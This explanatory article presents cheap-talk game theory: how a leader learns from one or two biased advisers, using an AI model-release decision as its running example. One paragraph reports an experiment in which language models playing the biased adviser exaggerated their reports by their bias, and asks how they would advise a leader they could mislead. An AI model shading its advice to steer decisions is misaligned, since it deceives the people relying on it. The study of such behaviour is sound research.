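# Consulting Experts with Opposing Biases Before a Decision

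## Why one biased adviser holds back information

A leader who lacks the knowledge to make a decision can consult two experts who have it and who want different outcomes. For example, the head of an AI company may have to decide how widely to release a new model. She could keep it inside the company, give it to a few vetted customers, sell access to anybody, or choose something in between. Her product team has watched customers use the model, and her safety team has tested how it could be misused, so both know more than she does about how wide a release would be wise. The product team wants a somewhat wider release than she would choose if she knew what the team knows, and the safety team wants a narrower one. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a leader can learn from such advisers, and the theory starts with the case where she hears only one of them.

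### The terms

The *state*, written θ (theta), is the fact that determines which decision is best for the leader. A real release depends on hundreds of facts, and one number cannot record them all. In *Lecture 24*, an MIT OpenCourseWare class on cheap talk, Ball (2025) suggests reading the state as a summary, the decision the leader would make if she knew everything relevant. If 0 means no release and 1 means release to everybody, θ = 0.3 means that the best release for her is three tenths of the way from 0 to 1.

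An adviser's *bias*, written b, is the distance between the decision he wants and the one the leader would want if fully informed. The head of product, with a bias of 0.1, wants 0.4 when the best release is 0.3 and 0.8 when it is 0.7. He and the leader agree that a safer model deserves a wider release, but he always wants it 0.1 wider. The leader knows his bias but not the state.

*Cheap talk* means messages that take no money or effort to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. A product head's assurance that customers will use the model responsibly is cheap talk if the leader has no way to look into it. Such talk can still have value because, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*, the leader's response has consequences, and a misinformed leader can make a mistake that hurts the adviser too.

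An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. The leader's beliefs must also match what the adviser does, so she cannot be systematically fooled. The *loss* is the average squared distance between the decision taken and the leader's best decision.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

The standard model of a single biased adviser comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982). In its simplest version, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser sees θ and sends a message to the leader, who then picks a decision y. The leader's loss is (y − θ)², and the adviser's is (y − θ − b)². The leader cannot commit beforehand to how she will respond to each message. Wolitzky (2024) gives this in *Lecture 4* as the difference between cheap talk and delegation, where the leader does commit to a rule.

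Because her loss is squared, her best decision after any message is the expected value of θ given that message. With no advice, she picks 1/2 and her expected loss is 1/12, about 0.083. If she learned θ exactly, her loss would be zero.

Suppose she tries for zero by asking the head of product to state θ and then doing as he reports. When θ is 0.3 and his bias is 0.1, he reports 0.4 because that gets him the release he wants. If she subtracts 0.1 from his reports because she knows his bias, he reports 0.5 instead. Farrell and Rabin make the general point that if she discounts his claims by any amount c, he claims θ + b + c. No discount removes the effect of his bias, and for any bias above zero, there is no equilibrium in which he reports the exact state.

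Farrell and Rabin argue that a message can be meaningful without being precise, so the leader may still have reason to listen to a biased adviser. Exact reports let the adviser exaggerate by just the amount he likes. If the leader responds only to a few coarse messages, the only exaggerations open to him may be too large to benefit him.

### Why he can name only an interval

Coarse messages are also the only kind possible in equilibrium. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, gives a short proof. Let u and v be two decisions that the leader takes in some equilibrium, with v the higher. At some state the adviser must be indifferent between them; below it he prefers u and above it he prefers v. His ideal decision at that state lies between u and v. So does the leader's, since she takes u only when the state is lower and v only when it is higher. Those two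 ideal decisions are b apart, so u and v must be at least b apart. Only a finite number of decisions with that spacing can fit between 0 and 1, and the leader takes each of them over a single unbroken interval of states.

In effect, the adviser tells the leader only which interval θ lies in, and the leader responds with the midpoint of that interval. The next step is to find where the boundaries between intervals can lie.

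Call the break points θ₁, θ₂ and so on, with θ₀ = 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. At a break point θᵢ the adviser must be indifferent between naming the interval below and naming the interval above. If he strictly preferred the upper one, he would also name it at states slightly below the break, and the leader could no longer take his word. With squared losses he is indifferent when the decision he wants, θᵢ + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

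θᵢ + b = ½ × [ (θᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ)/2 + (θᵢ + θᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Rearranged, this becomes

θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ = (θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, which Ball explains as follows. If two neighbouring intervals had equal length, their midpoints would average to the break point between them, but that average must exceed the break point by b. With the lower interval fixed, raising the average by b requires raising the upper midpoint by 2b, which requires raising the top end of the upper interval by 4b.

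The increasing length of the intervals deters exaggeration. An adviser who wants a wider release is always tempted to name the next interval up, but the longer that interval is, the further its midpoint overshoots what he wants.

### A bias of 1/12

Suppose the head of product has a bias of b = 1/12. With two messages, "low" and "high", the indifference condition puts the break at 1/2 − 2b = 1/3. If the leader hears "low", she knows θ is between 0 and 1/3 and picks 1/6. If she hears "high", she knows θ is between 1/3 and 1 and picks 2/3.

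At θ = 1/3 the adviser wants 5/12. The decisions 1/6 and 2/3 are each 1/4 away from that, so he is indifferent between them. At θ = 0.30 he wants about 0.38. "Low" now misses by 0.22 and "high" by 0.28, so he truthfully sends "low", although he would have liked a wider release than the one he gets. If the leader had tried to split the range evenly at 1/2, with decisions of 1/4 and 3/4, the adviser would have sent "high" at every state above 5/12, and she would have been wrong to take "high" to mean a state above 1/2.

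The loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12:

[ (1/3)³ + (2/3)³ ] / 12 = 1/36, or about 0.028

Advice from one biased adviser thus removes two thirds of the 0.083 she would lose by deciding alone, but how much it helps depends on the message. Her remaining error averages 0.009 after "low", the message that goes against the product team's wishes, and 0.037, four times as much, after "high". The pattern is reversed for a safety adviser with the same bias in the other direction. His break falls at 2/3, and he is most informative when he concedes that a wide release is fine.

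The adviser does not benefit from his vagueness. His average loss is the leader's plus b², which here totals 5/144. If she learned θ exactly, his loss would be b² alone, or 1/144. Ball explains that the leader's decisions always average out to the true average of the state, so the adviser's vagueness does not widen releases overall and only makes them less accurate, which he also dislikes. Before learning the state, he would gladly commit to reporting it exactly, but cheap talk gives him no way to do so, and once he knows the state he would rather exaggerate.

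### How much bias is too much

An equilibrium with N intervals exists only if the bias is below 1/(2N(N − 1)), since otherwise the growing intervals do not fit between 0 and 1. The limit is 1/4 for two intervals and 1/12 for three. The example above therefore sits exactly at the point where a third interval shrinks to nothing. Jiang gives the leader's loss with N intervals as 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which yields these figures:

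| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 1/12 (about 0.083) | 2 | 0.028 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

An adviser with a bias of 1/4 or more reveals nothing when heard alone. As the bias rises to 1/4, the break point at 1/2 − 2b falls to zero and the "low" interval vanishes. With a larger bias, he would want to send "high" in every state, so the leader learns nothing from the message and picks 1/2, as she would without advice.

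An adviser with a bias of 1/4 still wants a narrower release for a more dangerous model, and his own average loss would fall from about 0.146 to 0.0625 if the leader knew the truth. Their interests overlap a good deal, but they still cannot communicate. *Cheap Talk*, a dictionary entry by Krishna and Morgan (2018), lists three ways for a leader to get more out of biased experts: longer conversation, contracts, and advice from additional experts.

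### Many equilibria

With one adviser, the leader can do no better than the losses in the table, and she may do worse. If she ignores whatever the head of product tells her, he has no reason to make his words depend on the state, and if they don't, she is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one, even when the adviser and leader want exactly the same thing.

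With a bias of 1/20, there are equilibria with one interval (babbling), two intervals, and three intervals (the most informative). The leader's loss is 0.083 with one interval, 0.023 with two and 0.016 with three. Crawford and Sobel's original theorem states that every number of intervals up to the maximum is possible. The theorem was right, but its proof contained errors that went uncorrected for almost forty years, until Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

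There are two decent reasons to expect the most informative equilibrium. Before the state is known, the leader and the adviser both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Wolitzky also describes a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008. An equilibrium fails if an adviser who sees the lowest possible state would want to prove it if he could. An adviser with an upward bias has little reason to pretend that the state is zero, so the leader ought to believe him when he reports it. With a bias of 1/12, babbling fails the test badly. At θ = 0 the adviser wants 1/12 and the leader picks 1/2, so the adviser would much rather reveal the state and get 0. The two-interval equilibrium just passes, because its low decision of 1/6 is exactly as far from 1/12 as 0 is. In the uniform case, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

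Farrell and Rabin argue that people who share a language start from what words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They therefore find the idea of babbling between people with common interests absurd. But they reject the general rule that talk will reveal as much as incentives allow. Their counterexample is a job candidate who knows which of two tasks is worth doing but would rather be hired as a well-paid manager without revealing which. In one equilibrium she does reveal it, but this holds only because the employer treats even a refusal to answer as if it named one of the tasks.

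None of these arguments establishes which equilibrium the players will reach. Whether there are one or two advisers, a theorem may show that a leader can learn the state from them if everybody expects it, but the same advisers with the same biases can also reach an equilibrium in which she learns nothing.

Actual advisers may not play any of these equilibria. People seem to lie less than the theory predicts, as Farrell and Rabin remark, and language models in the adviser's role lie even less. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the state, the bias and the payoffs of the Crawford–Sobel game. Without further guidance, the models announced the state plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the state. On a scale from 0 (the messages carry no information about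 the state) to 1 (they carry all of it), the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, where the most informative equilibrium would give 0.18. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at least, was able to be vague. When told how many intervals to use, it named a correct one in 84 to 99 percent of its messages. But the "leader" in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, so it corrected for the exaggeration automatically, and naming an interval would have given the models a lower payoff than announcing the state plus their bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show how they would advise a leader whom they could mislead.

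## Theory: two opposed advisers who speak in turn

A leader may gain a great deal from hearing a second adviser, even one who knows exactly what the first one knows. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second adviser, who also sees the state θ, to the Crawford–Sobel model. The first adviser speaks in public, the second hears him and speaks next, and then the leader decides. Everybody knows both biases, and, as before, the advisers' messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

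If the first adviser told the truth voluntarily, the second would add nothing, as Krishna and Morgan (1999) remark in the working-paper version of *A Model of Expertise*. Any gain to the leader must therefore come from how each adviser's presence changes what the other will say. Real product and safety teams also know different things, which is a good reason to hear both. The model excludes this difference to isolate the strategic effect.

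### Two advisers who lean the same way

Suppose the leader first hears a head of product with a bias of 1/40 and then a head of sales with a bias of 1/9. Both want a wider release than she does. Asking each of them for θ and following the lower report would work if neither could hear the other. If both told the truth, neither could gain by changing his own report, since a higher report would have no effect and a lower one would move the decision away from what he wants.

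The plan fails when the advisers speak in turn. At θ = 0.5, the head of product says 0.525, which is exactly the release he wants. The head of sales wants 0.611. He could hold the decision at 0.5 by telling the truth, but he has no reason to, so he also says 0.525. The plan needs the second adviser to report the true state whatever the first one says, but he can't commit to doing that.

As with a single adviser, the decision maker learns only which interval contains the state. Krishna and Morgan concentrate on monotonic equilibria, in which a higher state never leads to a lower decision. At any break between two intervals, at least one adviser must like the lower decision at least as much as the higher one. Otherwise, at a state just below the break, the first adviser would propose the higher decision and the second would agree. The less biased adviser, here the head of product, meets this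 condition more easily. With him alone, each interval is 4 × 1/40 = 0.1 longer than the one below it. With both advisers, each must be *at least* 0.1 longer. Adding the second adviser therefore cannot slow the growth of the intervals, and faster growth means a longer top interval and a larger loss.

| Who advises | Breaks | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bias 1/40 alone | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.0083 |
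| Bias 1/9 alone | 0.28 | 0.0332 |
| Both, neither aware of the other | 0.10, 0.28, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.0081 |
| Both in turn, with three breaks and both used | 0.014, 0.128, 0.342 | 0.0247 |

The third row shows what she would get by overlaying the two advisers' intervals, provided neither adviser knows she is doing so. Once they know, the head of product has a reason to exaggerate when the state is just under 0.10, because the extra break at 0.28 shortens the next interval up and moves its midpoint closer to what he wants.

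In the last row, the head of sales fixes the top break. The interval above it has to be longer than the one below by 4/9, which squeezes all the lower intervals towards zero and makes the head of product's own advice coarser. Krishna and Morgan compare this to Gresham's law, with bad advice driving out good. The leader can avoid this by ignoring the head of sales, which returns her average loss to 0.0083, so a second adviser biased in the same direction harms her only if she uses his advice. The head of sales would also rather she ignored him, because his average loss is hers plus his squared bias, which comes to about 0.021 if she listens only to the head of product and 0.037 if she uses both.

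Krishna and Morgan construct a non-monotonic equilibrium, with biases of 11/160 and 3/20, in which the decision falls from 0.19 to about 0.15 as the state rises past 0.28, although all three people would prefer to keep it at 0.19. The first adviser doesn't propose 0.19 there because the second would respond by pushing the decision up to 0.67. The leader's loss in this equilibrium is 0.027, compared with 0.022 if she consulted only the first adviser.

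### Asking each adviser for the answer he dislikes

Now the advisers have opposing biases, 1/12 for the head of product and −1/12 for the head of safety. As before, the leader's loss is 0.028 if she hears only one of them, and each is most precise when he speaks against his own wishes.

The leader can therefore ask each of them only for his concession. The head of safety tells her whether the state is high, and the head of product tells her whether it is low. There is an equilibrium with breaks at 2/9 and 7/9:

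- If the head of product concedes that the state is low, she picks 1/9.
- If neither concedes, she picks 1/2.
- If the head of safety concedes that the state is high, she picks 8/9.

At θ = 2/9 the head of product wants 11/36, which is exactly halfway between 1/9 and 1/2, so he is indifferent about conceding. Below that he concedes, and above it he doesn't. The head of safety is in the mirror-image position at 7/9. The leader's loss is

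[ (2/9)³ + (5/9)³ + (2/9)³ ] / 12 ≈ 0.016

This removes about two fifths of the loss that remained with one adviser. Nobody has to punish anybody, and the order of speaking makes no difference. Krishna and Morgan mention equilibria of this sort, in which each adviser's strategy ignores the order and the leader still does better than with either adviser alone. But with equal and opposite biases of size b, the two outer intervals have length (1 − 4b)/3, so they vanish when b reaches 1/4, the same point at which a single adviser stops conveying any information.

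### The self-serving test

The leader can do far better if she lets the second adviser challenge the first. The head of safety goes first and names a number for θ. The head of product then agrees or proposes his own. Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, restates Krishna and Morgan's rule for the leader. She supposes that the first adviser told the truth and asks whether the second would then gain if she adopted his number. If he would, his proposal is self-serving, and she keeps the first adviser's number. Otherwise, she adopts the second adviser's number.

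For example, suppose the head of safety says the state is 0.45. If that were true, the head of product would want 0.533, and he would prefer anything between 0.45 and 0.617 to 0.45. The leader dismisses every proposal in that range. She adopts a proposal of 0.617 or more, because a head of product who knew the state was 0.45 would gain nothing from a release that wide. In general, the dismissed range runs from the first adviser's number, m, to m + 2b, where b is the second adviser's bias.

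Now suppose that the state is really 0.5 and the head of safety said 0.45 because he wants 0.417. The head of product wants 0.583. He can let 0.45 stand, which is 0.133 from what he wants, or he can propose 0.617, which is only 0.033 away. He proposes 0.617 and the leader adopts it. The head of safety ends up 0.2 from what he wanted, when the truth would have left him 0.083 away. His other options at θ = 0.5 are no better:

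| Head of safety says | Head of product's best answer | Decision | Distance from what the head of safety wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.167 |
| 0.45 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.200 |
| 0.49 | 0.657 | 0.657 | 0.240 |
| 0.50 (the truth) | agrees | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| 0.55 | agrees | 0.550 | 0.133 |

The smallest lies hurt the head of safety the most. An understatement of 0.01 lets the head of product move the decision up by almost a sixth of the scale. An overstatement goes unchallenged, but it moves the decision further from the narrow release the head of safety wants.

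After a truthful report of 0.5, the head of product can get either 0.5 or any value from 0.667 up. Both 0.5 and 0.667 are 1/12 from what he wants, so he may as well agree. The threshold has to be above the report by exactly twice his bias. If it were lower, he would override a truthful colleague, and if it were higher, small understatements would go uncorrected.

The leader does not promise to apply this test. Krishna and Morgan suggest thinking of her as choosing a language that gives every pair of messages a meaning, and the meanings are right when both advisers behave as expected. The head of safety is expected to tell the truth and the head of product to agree, and the leader then rightly believes them. The pair "0.45, then 0.617" should never occur, so the definition of equilibrium does not restrict what she believes after it. In this equilibrium she believes that the state is 0.617.

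That belief is the weak point of the construction. The head of product would answer 0.45 with exactly 0.617 only if the state lay between 0.45 and 0.533. A leader who worked this out would pick something near 0.49, and the head of safety would gain a little from his lie. So the test keeps advisers honest only if they expect her to believe the challenger's number, even though she could work out a better one. The equilibrium with the test is also only one of several. With biases of 1/12 and −1/12, she might lose 0.083 if she ignores both advisers, 0.028 if she ignores one, 0.016 in another equilibrium, or close to zero with the test.

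### Why some states stay hidden

The test can't reduce the leader's loss to zero, because a challenge must be far enough above the first adviser's number, and that isn't always possible when the number is close to 1. Suppose the state is 0.95 and the head of safety says 0.90. To pass the test, the head of product would have to propose at least 1.067, which the leader would never choose because no state is above 1. Relaxing the test to accept 1 wouldn't work either. If the state were 0.90, the head of product would want 0.983 and would claim 1, so a truthful report of 0.90 would no longer stand.

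Krishna and Morgan use this to prove that no equilibrium of the one-round game reveals every state. If one did, then at each state near the top the first adviser could pass off a slightly lower state as the true one, unless the second adviser had a reply that led to a decision at least as high as the true state. But the second adviser must not prefer that reply when the lower report is honest, so the resulting decision must be at least 2b above the report, and near the top no such decision exists. If the second adviser leans the other way, the same argument applies at the bottom.

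With the head of product speaking second, the test works for every state up to 1 − 2b, which is 5/6. Above 5/6 the head of safety tells her only that the state is somewhere in the top sixth, and she picks the midpoint, 11/12, whatever the head of product adds. The head of safety cannot improve on this by naming a lower number, because the head of product would challenge him and get a decision above 11/12. Her loss comes entirely from the top sixth:

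(1/6)³ / 12 = 1/2592, or about 0.0004

That is about one seventieth of her loss with either adviser alone. Both advisers also prefer it because each one's average loss falls from about 0.035 to 0.007.

Miura notes that if the state had no upper or lower limit, the test would reveal it completely in a single round. Some states stay hidden because the scale has limits, and some real decisions have limits too. For example, the widest release a company can give a model is to everyone.

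### How biased the second adviser can be

That calculation gives the same states whether the first adviser is slightly or far too cautious, as long as he leans the opposite way from the second. The leader's loss, (2b)³/12, depends only on the second adviser's bias. The table compares this with what she would lose if she heard the second adviser alone.

| Second adviser's bias | Loss with him alone | States revealed exactly, with an opposed first speaker | Loss with both |
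|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.013 | up to 0.92 | 0.00004 |
| 1/12 | 0.028 | up to 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| 0.12 | 0.035 | up to 0.76 | 0.001 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | up to 0.60 | 0.005 |
| 1/4 | 0.083 | up to 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 | 0.083 | up to 0.33 | 0.025 |
| 0.45 | 0.083 | up to 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 1/2 or more | 0.083 | none | 0.083 |

The rows from 1/4 to 0.45 are surprising. At a bias of 1/4, two advisers who would each be useless alone can together reveal half of all states exactly. Krishna and Morgan prove that, for any bias below 1/2, the leader learns more in this equilibrium than in the best one with the second adviser alone. When the second adviser speaks alone, his top interval always starts below 1 − 2b, whereas the test reveals every state below 1 − 2b exactly.

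### Extremists and the order of speaking

In this model, an adviser with a bias of 1/2 or more in either direction is an *extremist*, meaning that in every state he prefers any decision further in his direction to the one that is best for the leader. If the leader ought to release a model to everybody, a head of safety with a bias of −1/2 would want half a release, and would be equally content with no release and a full one. Anybody less biased is a *moderate*, including advisers with biases between 1/4 and 1/2, who would be useless if consulted alone.

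When an extremist speaks second, his challenge would have to lie at least 2b above the first adviser's number, but 2b is at least the length of the entire scale. The leader can therefore never reward a challenge, so the first adviser has no reason to fear one. Coarse intervals don't help the leader either if both advisers are extremists. Without the threat of a challenge, at least one adviser must be indifferent between the decisions on either side of any break between intervals. The decision below the break lies at or under it, so an extremist could be indifferent only if the decision above were at least 2b higher than the break, which is also off the scale. Two opposed extremists therefore reveal nothing in any monotonic equilibrium. Krishna and Morgan call this the crossfire effect, after *Crossfire*, an American television show whose regular debates between a committed right-winger and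 a committed left-winger they found "singularly uninformative".

An extremist can still be useful next to a moderate, provided that the moderate has the last word. In Krishna and Morgan's example, the extremist has a bias of −1/2 and the moderate one of 1/3. If the extremist speaks first, the moderate's threat to challenge him keeps him honest at every state up to 1/3, and the leader's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.025. If the moderate speaks first and the extremist second, she learns nothing in any monotonic equilibrium. The advisers and their knowledge are the same, and the order alone makes the difference. (A moderate with a bias under 1/4 would do less badly in the first seat, since she could ignore the extremist and take the moderate's coarse advice.)

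For two moderates the order matters less, but under the formula the leader's loss is still smaller if she hears the less biased one last. If the head of product has a bias of 1/12 and the head of safety one of −0.2, her loss under the test is 0.0004 when the head of product answers and 0.005 when the head of safety does. In this model she should hear the adviser she trusts most after the others, because the final speaker's bias determines how large a correction she has to be willing to accept. Krishna and Morgan expect the same construction to work with three or more advisers as long as the least biased of them doesn't speak first. They leave open whether the additional advisers could improve on it.

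### A round of rebuttal

The states that stay hidden are at the end of the scale towards which the second adviser leans. When the head of product speaks after the head of safety, the top sixth stays hidden. If they swapped places, the bottom sixth would stay hidden instead. Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate, in which the first adviser may rebut the second, can reveal every state.

It can do so when the two biases sum to at most 1/2 in size, and the ranges of the two tests show why. With the head of product answering, the test works up to 1 minus twice his bias. With the head of safety answering, it works from twice the size of his bias upwards. The two ranges cover the whole scale if they meet, which requires that

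2 × (size of one bias + size of the other) ≤ 1

Biases of 1/12 and −1/12 satisfy this easily. The leader can choose any cutoff between 1/6 and 5/6, say 1/2. The head of safety speaks first. If he names a number up to 1/2, the head of product may challenge it, and the leader applies the test as before. If he says the state is above 1/2, the head of product must name the exact number. The head of safety may then rebut him, and the leader applies the test to the rebuttal.

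Suppose θ = 0.9, one of the states that stayed hidden in a single round. The head of safety says that the state is above 1/2, and the head of product would like to say 0.95. If he does, the head of safety, who wants 0.817, can answer with 0.783. This answer passes the test because it is 1/6 below 0.95, so the head of safety would not have benefited from it had 0.95 been true. The outcome is then 0.2 below the 0.983 that the head of product wants, whereas telling the truth would have left it only 0.083 below. He therefore says 0.9, and the head of safety does not dispute it.

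The head of safety has no reason to place the state in the wrong half either. If he falsely put it at 0.45, the head of product would challenge with 0.983, pass the test and get exactly the release he wants. If the state were 0.3 and the head of safety said it was above 1/2, the head of product could still name 0.3, so the head of safety would gain nothing.

With biases of 1/3 and −1/3, one test works for states up to 1/3 and the other for states from 2/3 up, so neither covers the states in between. Two moderate advisers can therefore be too far apart for this kind of rebuttal to reveal everything, even though each would be a useful second speaker in a single round.

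### Perfect knowledge and known biases

Krishna and Morgan call their model only a partial description of how to choose advisers, because it makes the strong assumptions that both advisers know the state perfectly and that everybody knows how biased they are. In the model, each adviser also speaks only once, in a fixed order, whereas people in an ordinary meeting can go back and forth.

Perfect knowledge matters because the test treats any disagreement as a sign that somebody lied. If the head of safety honestly measured 0.50 and the head of product 0.52, the head of product's best answer would be 0.667, and the leader would adopt it.

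The test tolerates mistakes about biases better, at least if the advisers know what mistake the leader is making. Suppose she thinks the head of product has a bias of 1/12 when it is really 0.10. She then draws her line too low, so he would override a truthful report of 0.5. The head of safety foresees this and reports 0.517 instead, which is just high enough for the head of product to agree, and the leader's decision is off by 0.017. If she thought him more biased than he was, the head of safety could understate the state by the amount of her mistake, and the leader would still believe the report. In both cases, the error in the release is only as large as her error about the bias.

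Matters are different if each adviser's bias is known only to that adviser, since neither can then work out how the other will respond. In *Advice from Multiple Experts*, Li analyses an example with two perfectly informed advisers and finds that consulting both is still better than consulting one. The leader learns most when they report at the same time, less when they speak in turn, and least when the second adviser can only decide whether to block the first one's message.

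## Theory: two opposed advisers who report at the same time

If the leader asks the heads of product and safety for separate memos, neither can read the other's memo before writing his own, so neither can challenge what the other wrote. She can still compare the memos. Suppose both heads know the state exactly and she expects both to report it. If the memos name different numbers, she knows that at least one of them lied, but not which.

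When the advisers contradict each other, the decision maker must still form a belief about the state, and the belief they expect her to form determines whether lying is worthwhile. Honest advisers never contradict each other in this model, so she is again free to believe anything when a contradiction occurs. Economists who made different assumptions about that belief calculated very different losses for the same two advisers.

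### Ignoring both reports

The political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel used the simplest rule in a 1989 model where two legislative committees know what a policy would do and the full legislature does not. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues restate the model in Crawford–Sobel terms in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2016), with biases of b and −b. The leader follows the two reports if they match, but if they conflict, she ignores both and picks 1/2, as she would without advice.

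With biases of 0.1 and −0.1, this threat works at θ = 0.2. The head of product wants 0.3, so the truth leaves him 0.1 away from what he wants, while conflicting reports would lead to 1/2 and leave him 0.2 away. The head of safety wants 0.1, which is even farther from 1/2. But the threat fails at θ = 0.4, because the head of product then wants 0.5 and can get it by naming any wrong number.

In general, the threat keeps both advisers honest only if the state is at least 2b away from 1/2. The leader therefore learns every state below 0.3 or above 0.7. Between those points she learns only that the state is somewhere in the middle, and she picks 1/2. Her loss comes entirely from this middle range, which is 4b long:

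(4b)³ / 12 = 16b³/3, or 0.0053 when b = 0.1

So the advisers tell her the truth when it is far from what she would have done without their advice. The range they hide runs from 0.1 to 0.9 when b = 0.2 and covers the whole scale when b = 1/4.

### Responding to what the reports say

In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), Krishna and Morgan showed that two opposed committees can reveal everything they know to a legislature that is free to choose any policy. In their equilibrium, when the committees report different numbers, the legislature's belief depends on both numbers.

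Suppose the biases are again 0.1 and −0.1, the head of product reports 0.55 and the head of safety reports 0.50. The leader needs a response that would not reward either of them for lying:

- If the truth is 0.50, the head of product lied. He wants 0.60, so he gains from any decision between 0.50 and 0.70.
- If the truth is 0.55, the head of safety lied. He wants 0.45, so he gains from any decision between 0.35 and 0.55.

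Any decision between 0.35 and 0.70 would therefore reward one of the two possible liars. To avoid this, she has to pick 0.35 or less, or 0.70 or more, and believe that the state is in the range she picks, although neither adviser said so.

When the two reports are almost identical, the range she must avoid extends above them by twice the head of product's bias and below them by twice the head of safety's. For reports near the middle of the scale, there is room outside this range only if the sizes of the two biases sum to at most 1/2. Battaglini (1999, *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*) proves that when opposed advisers report at the same time, full revelation is possible if and only if this condition holds. Krishna and Morgan's debate with a rebuttal needs the same condition. If the biases are equal and opposite, each can be at most 1/4 in size.

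| Advice | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Two at once, she ignores conflicting reports | 0.0053 | 0.043 |
| Two in turn, with the self-serving test | 0.0007 | 0.0053 |
| Two at once, her response depends on the reports | 0 | 0 |

Two advisers who lean the same way could collude to defeat the rule of following the lower report, as Battaglini points out. Heads of product and sales with biases of 1/40 and 1/9 could agree to add 1/40 to the truth. The head of product would get exactly what he wants, the head of sales would get closer to what he wants, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement. Advisers with opposing biases have no such deal if the alternative is full revelation, because any decision other than θ makes at least one of them worse off.

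### The dispute over Congress

Krehbiel replied to Krishna and Morgan in 2001. He argued that their equilibrium is a less plausible account of how committees signal what they know, and that it fits the evidence on congressional rules poorly.

The legislature may choose any policy under an open rule, but only between one committee's proposal and the status quo under a closed rule. Studies of Congress had found that restrictive rules are more common when the committees differ more in what they want.

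The older equilibria fit this pattern. Battaglini and colleagues' formulas for them imply that the legislature does better under the closed rule if b is above 1/8. At b = 0.2, its loss is 0.019 under the closed rule and 0.043 under the open rule, while at b = 0.1 the closed rule is slightly worse (0.0073 against 0.0053). In Krishna and Morgan's equilibria, the legislature already learns everything that opposed committees know under the open rule, so a closed rule can only make it worse off. Its loss under the closed rule is 0.0013 at b = 0.1 and 0.011 at b = 0.2.

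This is some indirect evidence against Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium as a description of Congress. Legislatures may restrict amendments for reasons unrelated to information. Battaglini and colleagues also note that judging the committees' behaviour properly requires knowing what they knew, which field data rarely record. In their laboratory test, the results looked more like Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium when biases were small and more like Gilligan and Krehbiel's when they were large.

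### What a small chance of error does

Battaglini has a different objection to full revelation on a single scale. He constructs beliefs that achieve it, but with those beliefs the leader in the example above would conclude from reports of 0.55 and 0.50 that the state is 0. He calls such equilibria "just a theoretical possibility" and does not claim that any of them is plausible.

His test lets the advisers make rare mistakes. With a small probability, an adviser sees a random number instead of the state and cannot tell that he has done so. Honest advisers will now sometimes contradict each other, and when they do, the leader can infer that most likely one is right and the other is mistaken. If every state is equally likely, and so is every mistaken number, she has no reason to favour either report, so she picks a number very close to the midpoint between them.

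Truthful reporting is then no longer an equilibrium. At θ = 0.5, the head of product wants 0.6. If he reports 0.7 and his colleague truthfully reports 0.5, the leader picks about 0.6. Making mistakes rarer does not help, because the temptation depends on what she believes after a contradiction, not on how often contradictions occur. Battaglini proves that, whatever the advisers' biases, no equilibrium in which both report exactly what they see survives even the smallest chance of error. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives it. The more robust equilibrium he recommends requires a decision with more than one dimension.

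Gilligan and Krehbiel's response is not much better, because a leader who goes back to 0.5 after reports of 0.20 and 0.25 throws away good evidence. Battaglini and colleagues explain that when mistakes are rare, two at once are much rarer than one, so at least one report is probably right and the leader should use it.

Full revelation also requires the leader to overreact to small differences. If advisers with biases of 0.1 and −0.1 report 0.500 and 0.501, she must choose a decision about 0.2 away from both reports, by the argument about rewarding liars. *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) reports that Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) studied equilibria in which a tiny disagreement has only a tiny effect on the decision, and found that none of them is fully revealing if the scale has limits.

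### Giving each adviser half of the answer

Ambrus and Lu found that advisers who make rare mistakes can still reveal almost everything. The leader divides the scale into many small cells and asks each adviser for one part of a cell's label. Every pair of parts identifies some cell, so she never hears an impossible combination and never has to decide what to believe after one.

For example, the following labelling works with biases of 0.03 and −0.03. The scale is divided into 100 equal cells, numbered 00 to 99. The head of safety reports the last digit of θ's cell number. The head of product adds that number's two digits and reports the last digit of the sum. If θ is 0.473, it lies in cell 47, so the head of safety reports 7 and the head of product reports 1, because 4 + 7 = 11. Only cell 47 fits both reports, so the leader picks its midpoint, 0.475.

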